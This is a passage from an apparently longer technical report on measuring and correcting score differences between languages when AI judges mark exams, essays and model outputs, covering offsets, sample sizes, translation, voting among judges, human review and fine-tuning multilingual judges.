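Adjusting the marks until the English and Swahili averages for this year's exam are equal would save a school the work of translating, but it would also erase real differences in the quality of students' work. Suppose the average is 5.6 in English and 6.9 in Swahili, and parallel answers show that 0.8 of the gap comes from the grading. The other 0.5 comes from better work by the students who wrote in Swahili, so subtracting the full 1.3 would mark each of them 0.5 too low.

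*XQ-MEval* (2026) applies the same principle to software that scores translations. It took human translations of the same sentences into nine languages, used GPT-4o to insert serious errors, and kept only the errors that native speakers approved. A Lao and a German translation with three errors each should therefore get the same score. Standardising the scores in each language against these translations brought the software's rankings slightly closer to the intended quality. For COMET, a widely used program, the rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93. But most programs' scores differed more between languages as the number of errors rose. COMET's spread grew from 2.5% of the average score with one error to 7.6% with five, so a single offset per language would correct weak translations too little and strong ones too much.

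Parallel answers also allow a correction that uses several judges and no human marks. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, have every judge score the same items in every language, then subtract whatever is peculiar to one judge in one language:

adjustment = judge's average in that language − judge's overall average − all judges' average in that language + overall average

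They point out that this method cannot detect a shift that all the judges share, and that it can remove real differences in how well judges handle a language. If one judge adds 0.8 marks in Swahili and another adds 0.4, the method leaves both adding 0.6. Mahmood and colleagues report that the method raised a five-judge panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. But the five judges' adjustments in any language add up to zero, so they cannot change the panel's average, and it is unclear where the gain came from.

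### How many pairs an offset needs

If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the number of pairs needed for a given 95% margin of error is:

n = (1.96 × s ÷ margin)²

| Margin of error | Pairs, if s = 1 | Pairs, if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 384 | 864 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 216 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 |

A school needs a more precise offset when more students are near the pass mark. If marks have a standard deviation of 2 and the pass mark is at the average, an offset that is wrong by 0.1 changes the result for about 2% of students, and one that is wrong by 0.3 changes it for about 6%.

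Detecting a judge's bias takes far fewer answers than measuring it. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open models with human markers on three sets of English essays. For 200 combinations of model, prompt, criterion and data, they looked for the smallest sample whose 95% interval for the average bias excluded zero. The median was ten essays on one set and five, the smallest number they tried, on the other two. But on two of the sets, a tenth of the combinations needed about 176 essays or more. One combination needed 1,460, and for two others the whole dataset was not enough.

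The small samples were enough to detect the bias where it was large, at around one point on a five-point scale, but they would not be enough to correct it. With five essays and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.9, so if the estimated bias is one point, the true bias could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting such biases with small human-marked samples before considering retraining, which is sensible if the samples are large enough to estimate the bias precisely.

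A judge's overall error can be similar whether its offset is estimated well or poorly. Sunkavalli corrected AI marks for the Portuguese essays with offsets from 10, 30 or 100 human-marked essays, then tested the corrections on other essays. The typical error (the root mean square) fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Although these three results are close, errors of that size imply that an offset from 10 essays has a margin of error of about 100 points, compared with about 30 for an offset from 100 essays. Unlike an error in one student's mark, an error in the offset shifts every student's mark in the same direction.

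### What offsets correct and what they leave

Zhou and colleagues tested offsets on the four reward models and four categories of material in which they had found large differences in acceptance rates. They subtracted each language's offset from its scores and kept one threshold for all 23 languages. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates shrank by 60.9% on average, from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. The remaining gap is no larger than chance alone could produce.

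The result somewhat overstates how well the correction works, because they estimated the offsets on the same items they used for the test. That guarantees equal averages in every language on those items, but the offsets would do less well on new ones. They also did not try the correction on prompted AI judges, whose whole-number scores leave less room for fine adjustment.

Acceptance rates can be equal across languages even when decisions about individual answers differ. In the example at the start of this section, answer C might claim that the heavier stone lands first, using a Swahili phrase that the judge misreads. The judge takes off two marks for the claim in English and none in Swahili. Answers C and D then both score 7 in Swahili, although they deserve 5 and 7. An offset large enough to fail C would fail D too. Statisticians call this an interaction between language and item, because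 the effect of the language depends on which answer the judge is reading.

After removing each language's average, Zhou and colleagues found that 18.8% of the remaining variance in scores came from this interaction. The share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM-Qwen2 to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma. The other 81.2% came from item differences shared by all the languages, which implies a correlation of about 0.81 between scores in any two languages. By the formula in the previous section, about one response in five would still pass in only one of the two languages, even after a perfect offset correction.

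Scores also varied more in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.9 in English and 4.7 in Persian. Even if scores were adjusted to make the averages equal, about 16% of English responses and 10% of Persian ones would pass a threshold six points above the average.

### Matching the whole distribution

To correct the spread of scores as well as their average, the tester can stretch or compress them:

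corrected score = reference average + (reference standard deviation ÷ language's standard deviation) × (score − language's average)

A more flexible method, called equipercentile matching, replaces each score with the reference score at the same rank. If 70% of the Swahili versions score below 8 and 70% of the English versions score below 7, a Swahili 8 becomes a 7. Sunkavalli compared these methods, using human marks as the reference and 100 essays to fit each correction:

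| Correction | Typical error on other essays, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset | 160 |
| Average and spread | 154 |
| Equipercentile matching | 178 |

The difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance. Equipercentile matching did worse because it has to estimate the whole score distribution, and with 100 essays it partly fitted the quirks of that sample.

Correcting the spread of scores can also increase the error. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They fitted corrections on a fifth of the assignments and applied them to the rest. Adding 3.9 marks to Claude Opus 4.6's scores reduced its average error from 7.39 marks out of 100 to 6.71. Matching the human markers' spread as well raised the error to 7.58,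 higher than with no correction.

The AI marks clustered near 61, so restoring the human spread meant stretching them by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, which enlarged every mistake by the same factor. The same could happen between languages. If Swahili scores cluster because the judge reads Swahili poorly, stretching them makes its guesses look more confident without making them more accurate. A tester should start with an offset and correct the spread only if that reduces the error on answers not used to fit the correction. None of these methods can separate C from D, because each applies the same correction to equal Swahili scores.

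### Ranking within each language

A foundation can avoid offsets by ranking applicants only against others who wrote in the same language and choosing, say, the top tenth of each group. This cancels a constant shift, as the reserved scholarships in the previous section do, and also a difference in spread. It requires no parallel applications or human marks.

Ranking applicants separately within each language assumes that the groups are equally strong. If 15% of the Swahili applicants and 8% of the English ones deserve a scholarship, giving scholarships to 10% of each group turns away good Swahili applicants in favour of weaker English ones. Equalising the average scores of ordinary exam answers has the same flaw. Ranking also works poorly in small groups, where a place depends on who else happened to apply. It suits competitions that already reserve places by language, but an exam with a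 fixed standard has to be able to pass everyone who meets it.

### Human review near the pass mark

Correction still leaves many pass/fail decisions wrong. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in Sunkavalli's audit passed under human marking but failed under Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Correcting Nova Lite's scores with an offset calculated from 100 essays cut these false failures to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of results were still wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of his judges should make pass/fail decisions unaided, even after correction.

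Many of these mistakes concern work close to the pass mark, where a small error changes the result. Suppose corrected marks have a standard deviation of 2, the pass mark is at the average, and teachers' marks differ from the corrected ones with a standard deviation of 1. If teachers re-mark everything within a certain distance of the pass mark and their marks count as correct, a bell curve gives these results:

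| Distance from the pass mark | Answers re-marked | Wrong results remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 15% |
| 0.5 marks | 20% | 7% |
| 1 mark | 38% | 2.5% |
| 2 marks | 68% | 0.2% |

Re-marking about two-fifths of the answers removes more than four-fifths of the wrong results. The range of scores to re-mark should be wider in languages where the judge is less accurate, and a school can identify those languages only by using human marks in each one. Teachers should also check a few answers far from the pass mark, since a judge that completely misreads a Swahili answer may give it a score well outside the range.

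Researchers often recommend human review even where AI marking works well. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that language models scored Estonian essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, but still recommends that people remain responsible for final decisions. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that human graders compare borderline cases with one another, and recommends that AI systems flag uncertain or inconsistent cases for review.

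### Are different pass marks unequal treatment?

Subtracting 0.8 from Swahili scores and keeping the pass mark at 6 has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the Swahili pass mark to 6.8. A student who fails with 6.5 in Swahili while a classmate passes with 6.5 in English may reasonably object that the school holds Swahili writers to a higher standard.

A common pass mark holds students to different standards when the AI judge grades some languages more generously than others. If the judge adds 0.8 marks to Swahili answers, a 6 in Swahili represents weaker work than a 6 in English, and separate pass marks restore a single standard. Schools do something similar when they lower the pass mark for an exam that turned out to be unusually hard.

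This reply holds for the average student but not for every student. Answers D and E got no bonus in Swahili, yet the correction subtracts 0.8 marks from each. With a pass mark of 7, D would pass in English and fail in Swahili only because of the correction. A fair offset therefore also needs human review near the pass mark. The reply also depends on parallel evidence, because an offset based on ordinary exam averages would penalise students for their group's performance. Separate pass marks also require the school to identify the language, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

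### When to estimate the offset again

An offset applies only to the judge, instructions and kind of work it was estimated for. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Skywork-Gemma gave English the highest average of the 23 languages on reasoning and the lowest on safety, so an offset estimated from one category would have widened the gap in the other. Corsi and colleagues found that the most accurate model differed between universities, even though all the assignments were in psychology. The offset therefore needs to be estimated again for each new subject, rubric or request.

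So does a new version of the model, but a new offset may not be enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change and propose checking for them with about 200 test judgments before switching:

| What changes | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The level of the scores | The order stays about as stable as between two runs of one version | Estimate a new offset |
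| The order of the answers | The order changes more than it does between two runs of one version | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| The ability to tell good work from bad | More than half of the scores are identical, or good and flawed work score almost the same | Do not use the new version |

When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score, which no offset could repair, though it still wrote a specific justification for each. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on a larger collection, so an offset based on the small set would have corrected too little. Zhang and Yang did not compare languages, but an update could affect Swahili and English differently, so a school has to repeat the check in each language it uses.

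A smaller check can show when a full one is needed. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring the same 20 essays would detect four of his five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays. One of his judges became unavailable partway through the study, so a school should save the old version's scores for its test set while it can still run that version.

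## Translating the work, combining judges and retraining them

An offset corrects the average score but not the errors a judge makes when it misreads individual answers. If a judge handles Swahili poorly, a more direct remedy is to translate each answer into English before judging it, which is called translate-then-score. Other remedies are to collect several verdicts on each answer or to train the judge further.

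### Translating answers before scoring them

Translate-then-score is common in automated marking for two international school tests, PIRLS (reading) and TIMSS (mathematics and science). Students write in many languages, and *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit* (Bezirhan, Jung and von Davier, 2026) explains that translating their answers into English lets one scoring system handle all of them. Newer systems translate and score in one prompt. Even when a system scores the original text, test programmes often keep the English translations for quality checks and human review.

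Scoring everything in English also means that one pass mark is enough. Separate pass marks depend on identifying the language, which can fail when a text mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi safety prompts inside an English wrapper, a language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. Because the English pass mark was lower, the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

But translation can also be unfair, because any bonus or penalty the judge gives translated text affects only the students who wrote in another language. A tester can estimate this effect by translating a sample of English answers into Swahili and back, then checking whether their scores change. The estimate is rough because these answers are translated twice instead of once.

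### Checking marks without translation

In a 2026 study, Bezirhan and colleagues examined whether one of the quality checks still needs English translations. The check, called LiRA, looks for inconsistent marks without a second marker. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each answer, it finds the three most similar answers and takes a vote among their marks, weighted by similarity.

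Suppose the three nearest answers have marks of 1, 1 and 0, and similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The mark of 1 has 1.7 of the total weight of 2.4, or 71%, so it becomes the benchmark. Reliability is the share of answers whose own mark matches the benchmark, with more weight for answers that have closer neighbours.

The researchers compared embeddings of GPT-4.1's English translations with embeddings of the original text. They used 11 PIRLS questions, each marked right or wrong, and more than 160,000 answers in 29 languages:

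| Embedding model | Reliability, English translations | Reliability, original text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.953 | 0.949 |
| Multilingual-E5 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| LaBSE | 0.950 | 0.947 |

The differences are tiny, although the original text gave slightly lower reliability in 31 of the 33 combinations of question and embedding model. Individual benchmarks changed more than the averages, and about 5% of answers got a different benchmark.

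The original-text version could include the 384 answers, about 0.24% of the total, that GPT-4.1 failed to translate. Adding them hardly changed reliability, but so few answers could not have changed it much. They matter more for coverage because, according to Bezirhan and colleagues, such failures usually cluster in low-resource languages and those with complex word forms.

These results support dropping translation from the reliability check. They don't show that an AI judge would score original answers as well as it scores translated ones, because LiRA checked marks that people had given.

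### What translation removes

Translation systems are built to produce fluent text, and Bezirhan and colleagues warn that they may therefore tidy up sentence fragments, unusual spelling and mixtures of languages. The systems may also change or leave out a phrase, which matters most in a short answer, where one phrase can decide the mark.

In a physics exam, some tidying during translation is useful, and it would have removed the German spelling mistakes that ChatGPT penalised in the 2023 exam. But a translation that repairs an ambiguous explanation gives the student marks for the translator's work. If the rubric gives marks for expression, the translation replaces the wording that the judge is supposed to assess.

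Translation can also hide good writing. Shan and Shao point to Japanese and Korean, which have elaborate forms of politeness, and to Arabic, whose formal and everyday varieties differ widely. A Korean applicant who addresses a scholarship panel with the right formality and one who sounds rude could both be translated as "I would like to apply." Shan and Shao suggest separating criteria that are the same in every language, such as factual accuracy, from those that depend on the language, such as formality. A school could then mark content from the translation and expression from the original.

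In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (March 2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues compared scores for translated and original text. They asked 11 models in eight languages about government actions that restrict human rights, and translated the replies into English. An AI judge rated each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the action) to 5 (strongly endorses it). As a check, they had Gemma 3 27B rate replies both in translation and in the original language.

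For most languages, the two sets of ratings had similar distributions. In Zulu, the translated replies got somewhat higher ratings on average and a larger share of extreme ratings. The researchers suspect that translation lost information. But the ratings of the English translations may have been more accurate, because *MM-Eval* found that judges' scores bunch towards the middle in languages they read poorly. Only people who read Zulu could determine which ratings were more accurate.

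The check could also have missed some changes in the other languages, because the distribution of scores stays the same if one answer's score rises from 2 to 4 and another's falls from 4 to 2. A tester should compare the two scores for each answer.

### Translating only to build a checklist

Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025), in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, use translation to help the judge decide what to look for, then have it judge the original text. Their method needs no training:

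1. The model summarises the main concepts of the task and, separately, of the response.
2. A translation program puts both texts into English.
3. The model writes one checklist from the translated response and the task's concepts, and another from the translated task and the response's concepts.
4. The judge reads the untranslated task and response with the combined checklist, answers the most important items and gives a verdict.

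They tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The first two rows show how often each judge chose the better of two responses on parts of MM-Eval. The last shows its rank correlation with human ratings of literary translations:

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B alone | With checklists | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 11 languages | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Chat, 7 languages | 72% | 75% | 73% |
| Literary translation | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

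In German chat, however, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The results for the other models came from an earlier paper, so differences in prompts may explain part of the gain. The study also did not test the checklist without translation, so it is unclear how much translation contributed.

### Voting among models

A majority vote can cancel mistakes that judges do not share. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, independently, two or more will be wrong on only 2.8% of answers (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will still be wrong on 10%.

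In their 2025 experiment, Fu and Liu took a majority vote among Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. They compared its consistency across languages with that of the least consistent of the three models. The best model is a harder test, so this table includes both, with consistency measured by Fleiss' kappa:

| Task | Yes/no: worst | Yes/no: vote | Yes/no: best | Grades: worst | Grades: vote | Grades: best |
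|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Conversation | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Fu and Liu report that the vote beat the worst model in eight of the ten settings. The count is nine using the figures in their main results, which give Aya's kappa for mathematics grades as 0.03 rather than the 0.07 they used for the comparison. But the vote beat the best model in only two settings. Its average kappa across all ten was 0.24, the same as Qwen 2.5's and below GPT-4o's 0.29.

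The vote therefore protects a school that might otherwise pick Llama, whose average was 0.16. A school that can test the three models first would do about as well with Qwen alone, with a third as many judgments. Every answer in that experiment was correct, so the vote's low kappa on translation may partly reflect how many answers it accepted.

Voting also cannot remove a score shift that all the judges share.

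### Using disagreement between languages

A school can also take several verdicts from one judge by translating each answer into several languages. A simple vote then decides the result. In June 2026, Fu and Lu proposed an alternative, the self-evolving multilingual judge, which uses any disagreement as a reason to look at the answer again:

1. The judge translates the question and the proposed answer into several languages, normally four.
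2. It judges each version separately as correct or incorrect and gives a reason.
3. A program calculates agreement, which is the share of pairs of verdicts that match.
4. If agreement is below 0.8, the program adds all the verdicts and reasons to the prompt, and the judge tries again.
5. The process stops when agreement is high enough, or after three rounds.

Four verdicts make six pairs. If three verdicts are "correct" and one is "incorrect", three of the six pairs match and agreement is 0.5. An even split gives 0.33. With four versions, a threshold of 0.8 therefore requires a unanimous verdict. Despite its name, the method changes only the prompt, not the model.

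Fu and Lu compared the methods using Qwen 2.5 7B. Half of the proposed answers were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy:

| Test set | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Second look in one language | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
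| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

On a sixth set, every method was close to guessing.

The vote across languages helped slightly on three sets but fell to about chance on XCOPA and Wino-X. Fu and Lu conclude that the verdicts were too noisy for simple voting. Noise alone doesn't explain the drop, because voting normally reduces independent errors. With three independent verdicts, each right 58.6% of the time, the majority would be right about 63% of the time. The verdicts probably shared errors, for instance because the translations changed the meaning. Pronouns are especially vulnerable, since a translation into a language with grammatical gender can reveal what "it" refers to or make it refer to the wrong thing. The way the study counted ties could also have lowered the result.

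Fu and Lu also argue that different languages supply complementary information. They counted an item as solved if the verdict was right in at least one language, and found that using several languages solved more items than repeated runs in one. This is weak evidence because, when there are only two possible verdicts, any disagreement guarantees that one of them is right. Guessing at random four times per item would solve about 94% of items by this measure.

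The comparison with reconsidering the answer in one language is more convincing. Reconsidering raised accuracy on Wino-X by 1.8 points, while the self-evolving judge raised it by 6.0. Stronger models improved too. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 went from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%.

When the first verdicts disagreed substantially, about 18% of verdicts changed in the next round. If the published rates all refer to the same set of verdicts, roughly a quarter to a third of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Accuracy peaked after three rounds and then declined, while consistency across languages kept rising. A school that tuned the method for consistency alone would have ended up with a less accurate judge.

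The method also takes a lot of computation, since one answer can require four translations and a dozen or more judgments. Fu and Lu suggest using the results to train a judge that needs less. They tested only yes/no verdicts, so it is unknown whether the method would improve grades.

### Training a judge in several languages

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. For a judge, each example contains a piece of work, a rubric and the correct verdict, often with written reasoning.

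A small experiment by Zubiaga and colleagues shows what training in more languages can do. They fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters as judges, using examples in English only or in English, Spanish and Basque. These are the correlations with the reference scores:

| Model and training languages | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, English only | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
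| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, all three | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Latxa 3.1, English only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Latxa 3.1, all three | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Training in all three languages nearly closed the DeepSeek model's gap between English and Basque, but made it slightly worse in English. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, did well in Basque even after English-only training. Choosing a model already adapted to the language can therefore help about as much as adding training examples in that language.

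M-Prometheus, a judge in several earlier experiments, covers more languages. To build it, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen 2.5 models and an existing English training set. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write tasks in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi from a thousand rubrics, then write five responses to each task, one for each score from 1 to 5. They paired responses with different scores to train the model to make comparisons, and added 80,000 scored translations. They kept the feedback in the training examples in English because training on translated feedback gave poor results.

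They also compared training on tasks written directly in three languages with training on translated tasks. The directly written tasks gave better results on MM-Eval (64.8% against 62.8%) and on literary translation, but the translated tasks gave better results on M-RewardBench (78.2% against 76.9%), which is itself translated from an English test set. A developer who relied on M-RewardBench would have chosen the translated training set, even though students' own writing doesn't read like translated text.

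The mR3 judges, from Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, cover 72 languages. The researchers began with more than 3 million examples and had a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge them in three ways:

- English instructions and English reasoning
- instructions in the language of the work, with English reasoning
- instructions and reasoning in the language of the work

They kept only examples that the model judged correctly all three ways and removed those a smaller model could reliably solve. From the remaining 441,199 examples they chose 100,000, favouring difficult ones, and trained Qwen 3 models on them in order from easiest to hardest.

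After training, mR3 still worked best with English instructions and reasoning, but its reasoning in other languages improved the most. Native speakers rated the factual correctness of its reasoning in their languages at 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.06 for the untrained model. This improvement matters to a school that shows students the reasons for a mark.

### Training against translationese

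Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't stop a judge from relying on shortcuts such as translationese. In their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a judge called DIBJudge on the mR3 examples with a different objective. It splits the model's internal representation of a text into two parts. The judge bases its verdict on one part. The other, used only in training, learns to predict how close the text is to English and how predictable its wording is. In words, training minimises:

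loss = judging error + β × information kept for the verdict + γ × error in predicting the shortcuts + λ × correlation between the two parts

The second term discourages the judge from keeping details it does not need. The third pushes information about the shortcuts into the unused part, and the fourth keeps that information out of the part that determines the verdict. The weights β, γ and λ control how much each term counts.

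Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the measured preference for machine text by 80%, 56% and 75% on the three datasets described earlier. The correlation between a response's length and its rating also fell from 0.55 to 0.31, although the researchers had not trained the judge to ignore length. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because two of the paper's analyses give different severities for the complete method, 0.031 and 0.147, and some of the test pairs contained little translationese.

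### What training improves

This table compares each judge with its untrained base model, as measured in its own paper:

| Judge and base model | M-RewardBench, before → after | MM-Eval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus, Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.8% → 79.5% | 68.2% → 77.3% |
| mR3, Qwen 2.5 14B | 77.2% → 85.4% | 78.0% → 81.5% |
| mR3, Qwen 3 8B | 86.6% → 88.4% | 82.0% → 84.8% |
| DIBJudge, Qwen 3 8B | 86.1% → 91.4% | 82.2% → 87.5% |

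The first two rows start from the same model, but its starting score on MM-Eval differs by almost ten points between them. Compared with the higher starting score, M-Prometheus shows no gain on that test. The gap between the starting scores may come from the prompts, so a school should try a better prompt before paying for training. The choice of base model also matters a great deal, since Qwen 3 8B without training beat M-Prometheus on both benchmarks.

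These figures are all pairwise accuracies, so they cannot show whether a judge gives higher scores in some languages than in others. M-Prometheus, for example, still showed large score shifts between languages in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Its training may be part of the reason. Claude wrote the training tasks and responses separately in each language, so M-Prometheus was never trained on the same response in two languages with the same score, and nothing directly taught it to use one scale for all languages.

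Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, train directly for consistency. Their method encourages a model to respond the same way to equivalent prompts, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. It improved consistency across 26 languages, but they tested it on the model's own answers, not on its grades. A similar method could train judges by penalising differences between the scores they give the same answer in different languages. The training would also need correct marks, or the judge could learn to give every answer the same score.

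### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can handle most answers if it passes the doubtful ones to a better judge. Liu and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study with Jev, the decision model that outputs probabilities. They treated the probability of Jev's chosen verdict as its confidence. On a separate set of examples, they found the threshold below which the least confident tenth of verdicts fell, then used that threshold on the test set:

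| Task | Jev alone | A random tenth to GPT-6.1 | The least confident tenth to GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking exam answers, accuracy | 89.57% | 90.22% | 92.73% |
| Choosing the better response, accuracy | 74.64% | 74.51% | 74.64% |
| Rating summaries, macro-F1 | 55.01 | 55.12 | 55.67 |

For exam answers, routing closed about half of the gap between Jev and GPT-6.1, which is 96.1% accurate on its own. At the study's prices, 1,000 judgments would cost about 11 cents with routing and 82 cents with GPT-6.1 alone. The random control shows that most of the improvement came from choosing the right answers to pass on.

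Routing barely helped with ratings, for two reasons. First, Jev's confidence barely predicted whether a rating was right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect summary rating, the correct one had the higher confidence about 55% of the time, compared with 84% for exam answers. Second, GPT-6.1 was hardly better than Jev at rating summaries, and it was worse than Jev at choosing between responses. Sending those tasks to Qwen3.8-27B instead improved results by less than one point.

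A school could instead send answers to teachers when the judge's confidence is low. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its verdicts on exam answers were 98.5% accurate, but only 47% of the answers met that threshold. For ratings of response quality, only 3.8% of its verdicts met the threshold, so teachers would have to rate nearly all the responses themselves. Of the verdicts that did meet it, 63% matched the human rating.

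The threshold needs checking in each language. If Jev is confidently wrong in Yoruba, few of its Yoruba mistakes will reach the stronger judge, even if routing works well on average.

### Costs and evidence

None of the studies of these methods measured whether they bring the average scores of parallel answers closer together. A school whose main problem is a score shift should therefore still estimate an offset, including after adopting one of these methods. The table runs roughly from the cheapest method to the most expensive:

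| Method | Cost | What it can correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing uncertain verdicts | A stronger judge for about one answer in ten | Mistakes the cheap judge is unsure about | Good for factual answers in 23 languages; little benefit for ratings |
| Translate-then-score | One translation per answer | Misreading of the work language | Common in international tests, but little direct evidence of equal treatment; unsuitable for marking style |
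| Vote among three models | Three judgments per answer | Mistakes the models do not share | Weak: it beat the best single model in two of ten settings |
| Checklists | Two translations and five model calls per answer | Faults a small judge would miss | Moderate: large gains on two of three tests, but with one model |
| Vote across languages | About four translations and four judgments per answer | Misreadings limited to one language | Poor: it fell to chance on two test sets |
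| Self-evolving judge | Four translations and up to a dozen or more judgments per answer | Wrong yes/no verdicts | Moderate: gains with five models, but no test on grades |
| Multilingual training | A large training set, then one judgment per answer | Low accuracy in weaker languages | Good for accuracy; M-Prometheus still showed score shifts |
| Training against translationese | The same, plus changes to the model's design | A preference for translated text | Promising, but from one study with an imperfect test |
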